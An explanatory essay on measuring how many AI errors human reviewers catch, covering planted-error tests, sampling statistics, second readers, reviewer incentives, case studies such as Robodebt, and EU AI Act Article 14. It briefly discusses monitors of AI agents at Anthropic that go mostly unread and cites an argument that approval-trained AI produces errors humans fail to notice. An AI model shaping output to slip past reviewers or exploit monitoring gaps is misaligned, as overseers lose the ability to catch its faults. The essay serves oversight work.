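An organisation choosing between human review and an automated check needs to know how many faults its own reviewers catch. It can't learn this from logs of approvals and rejections, so someone has to establish the right answer for at least some items, either by planting faults or by examining work a reviewer has already judged.

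### What override rates and review times show

VioGén is a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The Supervisor notes that this much agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers were judging for themselves.

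If three reviewers each check 1,000 outputs and override 50, each agrees with the AI 95% of the time, but that rate alone doesn't show how well any of them reviewed the outputs.

| | Faulty outputs | Faults caught | Sound outputs rejected | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent AI, careful reviewer | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 45 | 5 | 155 |
| Middling AI, reviewer who rejects at random | 100 | 5 | 45 | 95 |

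Checking the 50 overrides would expose the random reviewer, most of whose objections were wrong. It would not distinguish the careful reviewer from the inattentive one, because each was right in 45 of 50 objections. Telling those two apart requires checking their approvals. About 0.5% of the careful reviewer's approvals are faulty, compared with 16% of the inattentive reviewer's, so a random sample of 100 from each would usually be enough. Even if a sample of 100 contains no faulty approvals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

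The sample has to be random to support such an estimate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. Automated filters choose those 50. Reading them may be a good way to find serious incidents, but it can't show how many the monitors and filters missed. The EDPS adds that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect and does nothing for people whose cases fall outside the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

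Review times are useful mainly for spotting approvals that were too fast. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word report takes four minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in ten seconds hasn't read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the report, since they may have been answering email. Reviewers could easily meet a minimum review time by leaving the item open.

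### Planted errors in airport screening

Airports had this measurement problem long before AI review, because real bombs and guns almost never appear in passengers' bags. Many use threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real bag. The screener learns immediately whether they caught it, and the system records the result. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that EU rules lead many airports to retrain screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum and to let them return to work only after they pass a test.

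The planted threats also make targets more common, which should counteract the prevalence effect. The hit rate measured while the system is inserting threats might therefore be higher than it would be if an airport switched the system off.

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught an average of 88% of planted threats. To find out whether the planted images looked real, the researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The sample deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, the researchers found that 34% of planted images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8%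 of images of bags.

A screener who recognises the fakes may learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. Images of bags looked artificial less often when the weapon was harder to see, so the 88% may include many threats that were easy to find and obviously planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, since screeners considered two-thirds of the images realistic. But their study measured how the images looked, so it can't show how many real weapons the same screeners would catch.

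### Planting errors in AI output

A planted error must never reach anyone who might act on it. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the dangerous command didn't run even if a tester approved it. A hospital would similarly have to remove a false reading as soon as the radiologist had given a verdict, and make sure that time spent on planted cases didn't delay real patients' care.

Planting errors that are subtle enough to test reviewers is hard. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put 100 errors into ten scientific papers. AI reviewers did so well on the first set of errors that the test was useless for comparing them. To make the errors subtler, the researchers had to delete information that a careful reader would expect, as well as insert mistakes.

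*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a more elaborate design for papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Each paper had a clean copy, which revealed false alarms, and three copies with planted errors. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant, and each faulty copy usually contained only four, to resemble an ordinary paper. Both projects tested AI reviewers, but a test of human reviewers needs the same features, including clean copies, because without them a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

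Even carefully graded errors may differ from the ones an AI makes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training an AI on human approval pushes it towards work that looks right to human judges. Such training removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. An AI may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. If this is right, errors that a colleague invents will tend to be easier to catch than the AI's own. An organisation could instead reuse real AI errors that reviewers missed and someone found later, although this would still leave out errors that nobody found.

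The planted errors should also enter the process before any automated filter. Suppose a filter sends 80% of faulty outputs to a reviewer, who catches 60% of those. Planting errors directly in the reviewer's queue would give a catch rate of 60%, but the whole process catches only 48%.

### A worked example: 12 caught out of 20

Suppose an organisation plants 20 errors over a month and a reviewer catches 12. The estimated catch rate is 12/20, or 60%. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies by chance, is:

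√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.11

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 39% to 81%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 39% to 78%. The reviewer may therefore miss anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths of errors like these. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either way would take roughly 90 planted errors.

Twenty errors are too few for a fair pass mark. If the organisation required reviewers to catch 14, a reviewer whose true rate was 60% would pass a quarter of the time by luck, and one whose true rate was 80% would fail about 9% of the time. Results from a whole team, or from one reviewer over a year, are much more informative.

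The interval also assumes that the planted errors are like real ones. Suppose ten were blatant and ten subtle, and the reviewer caught nine of the blatant ones and three of the subtle ones. If 80% of the AI's real errors are subtle, the expected catch rate in ordinary work is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The test result of 60% would then be 18 points too high. Planting more errors in the same proportions would narrow the interval but not correct the overestimate.

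The organisation can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real faults got through, which it can't tell from the number of rejections alone. Suppose the reviewer correctly rejected 30 real faults in the same month. At a catch rate of 60%, there were about 50 real faults in total, so the reviewer missed about 20. At 42%, there were about 71, so the reviewer missed about 41.

### Independent second readers

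A second reader can catch mistakes the first missed, and these are the AI's real mistakes rather than planted ones. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. In the parallel version, each person judges the item without knowing what the other decided.

Reviewers stay more independent when they assess an output in parallel. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved an output faces the same pull towards agreement as someone who sees the AI's answer. Other examiners confirmed the FBI's false fingerprint match, so a second approval doesn't guarantee an independent judgement.

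If two people each catch 60% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). The real gain is usually smaller because some faults are hard for everyone. Two reviewers like the one in the example, who each catch 90% of blatant faults and 30% of subtle ones, would together catch 99% of the blatant faults but only 51% of the subtle ones, or 75% overall if there are equal numbers of each. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs, up to 19% will receive at least one objection, and someone has to resolve each objection.

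Having two readers also makes it possible to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 real faults and the second finds 28, of which 21 are the same. The second reader found 21 of the first reader's 30, or 70%. If the second reader catches 70% of all faults, the 28 they found are 70% of the total, which is therefore 40. Together the two readers found 37, so about three remain. But if both tend to find the same easy faults, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of what remains too low.

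Having a second person read everything doubles the work, and people may take less care when they know someone else will check. The EDPS recommends a second reader for critical decisions but doesn't measure how many AI errors this catches. An organisation could start by having a second person read a random sample of items, to see whether the additional errors they find justify the extra work.

### Training and temporary caution

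The EDPS recommends that training include cases where the system was wrong and instructions for responding to the most common failures. It cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Such training is more specific than a general course about AI like the one the physicians in Pakistan took, after which wrong suggestions still misled them.

If a reviewer catches 60% of planted errors before a course and 80% afterwards, they may only have become less willing to accept the AI's answers, which doesn't by itself make them better at finding errors.

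| | Planted errors caught | Sound outputs rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| After training, if only more cautious | 80% | 24% | 1.5 |
| After training, if better at recognising errors | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |

A course full of AI failures could easily produce the caution in the second row, because it teaches people to expect errors. In ordinary work they then find that errors are rare, and the prevalence effect would tend to undo that caution. Extra caution may still be worthwhile where missed faults have very serious consequences, but the organisation would have to keep renewing it.

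The evidence on AI review comes mostly from single sessions. The programmers who improved after feedback and the radiographers who learned to distrust a poor AI might have behaved differently a month later. An organisation could test whether training has a lasting effect by training half of its reviewers first, planting errors at unannounced times over the next six months, and comparing the two groups' catch rates and false alarms. Reviewers should know that errors will be planted but not when, because otherwise the test will measure how careful they are when they know they are being tested.

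Training can also fail when reviewers have no chance to use it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise signs of fatigue, but a reviewer who notices these signs at item 80 gains little if a quota requires 120 items by the end of the shift.

### Accountability for verdicts

Making reviewers answer for their mistakes might lead them to check more carefully, but the experiments on rewards suggest that accountability helps only when extra effort can reveal the error. Higher pay made people accept fewer wrong answers in the mazes, where careful checking would expose the flaw. People who researched a model's answers online still grew more confident in wrong ones when offered a bonus, perhaps because someone can work hard on a question of contract law and still misunderstand it. Both studies offered money rather than making people justify a verdict to a manager or colleague,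 so they are indirect evidence about accountability.

What the organisation holds people accountable for matters as well. A reviewer who wants to minimise harm should reject an output when its chance of being wrong exceeds:

cost of a wrong rejection ÷ (cost of a wrong rejection + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad for the organisation as a wrong rejection, reviewers should reject any output that is more than 9% likely to be wrong, as in the earlier example. But the reviewer may have different incentives. Suppose nobody traces missed errors back to individuals, while every rejection delays the queue and requires an explanation. If a wrong rejection is three times as bad for the reviewer as a miss, their threshold is 75%, so they will approve an output that they think is 70% likely to be wrong. Training in error recognition would not change this.

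Punishing reviewers for every miss could lead them to protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats and compares them with airline pilots, for whom a finding of "pilot error" can hide bad training, procedures or cockpit design. It recommends asking, after a missed alert, why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures were adequate. Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Everyone else may then believe that a human is in control.

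### Authority to object

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
- The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- The reviewer has agency, which includes being able to override a decision when appropriate.
- The reviewer has "fitting intentions", which means wanting to reduce the risks and taking the interests of affected people into account.

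An override button gives reviewers the formal power to object, but they may still lack the practical means to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, so an adviser who recognised that a category was wrong could still have good reason to leave it alone.

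Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override them, but policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of accuracy, so many employees processed them without proper review.

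We can't tell from these cases how many errors reviewers would have caught with more time and authority. Neither had a comparison group, and the algorithms may have been unfit for the job. The EDPS also warns against using human oversight to justify deploying a defective system. The cases do show a limit of testing reviewers with planted errors. A Polish adviser might have identified every wrong category in an exercise and then changed none at work, where a manager would see the result. An organisation should also record what happens after a real objection, including who overruled it and why.

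### Professionals with fair and unfair AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

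The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up numbers, which measured their performance as a potential employee. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would be a good employee or borrower. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

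The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They worked either alone, with a fair AI, or with a generic AI. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The AI graded each applicant and showed how every characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

People followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Working alone, they had tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic AI led people to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

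Participants often rejected the AI's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, and most participants would have earned more by following it every time. An employer looking only at override rates would have concluded that people were judging independently, but the AI still changed whom they chose, and their frequent disagreement didn't remove its discrimination.

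Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, but about as much with either AI as without one. People therefore still acted on their prejudices when they used the fair AI, but it didn't give them a new way to do so, which the researchers had feared it might.

The experiment was a severe test of fairness because it paid participants for choosing a productive employee or a reliable borrower, but not for treating applicants equally. Many employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw themselves as representing their company and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers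 data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment didn't test whether this would help, and a bank that gave such feedback only on repaid loans could strengthen the incentive to discriminate.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act names automation bias directly. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply it in a way that enables reviewers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

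- understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The second item, the duty concerning automation bias, requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers have become less biased. The professionals with the generic AI had received a specific warning about discrimination, yet they followed that AI no less than others followed the fair AI. The warning wasn't about automation bias, but the result is a reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

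*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and neglects how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but the hospital or agency using the system controls the workload, the targets and what happens to people who object. Still, Article 14 lets providers identify oversight measures for the user to carry out, so a provider could recommend planted errors or a limit on cases per shift.

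The law requires a second reviewer only for identifications by certain biometric systems. Before acting on one, the user must have at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority verify it separately. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where some of the most serious identifications are made.

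These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

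In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under this draft, having a person involved doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. An employer couldn't avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve every decision. The draft covers only classification, and *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King et al., 2026) reports that guidance on how to comply will follow. That guidance could call for providers to show, through planted-error tests with real reviewers and realistic workloads, that people can oversee a system effectively. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one.
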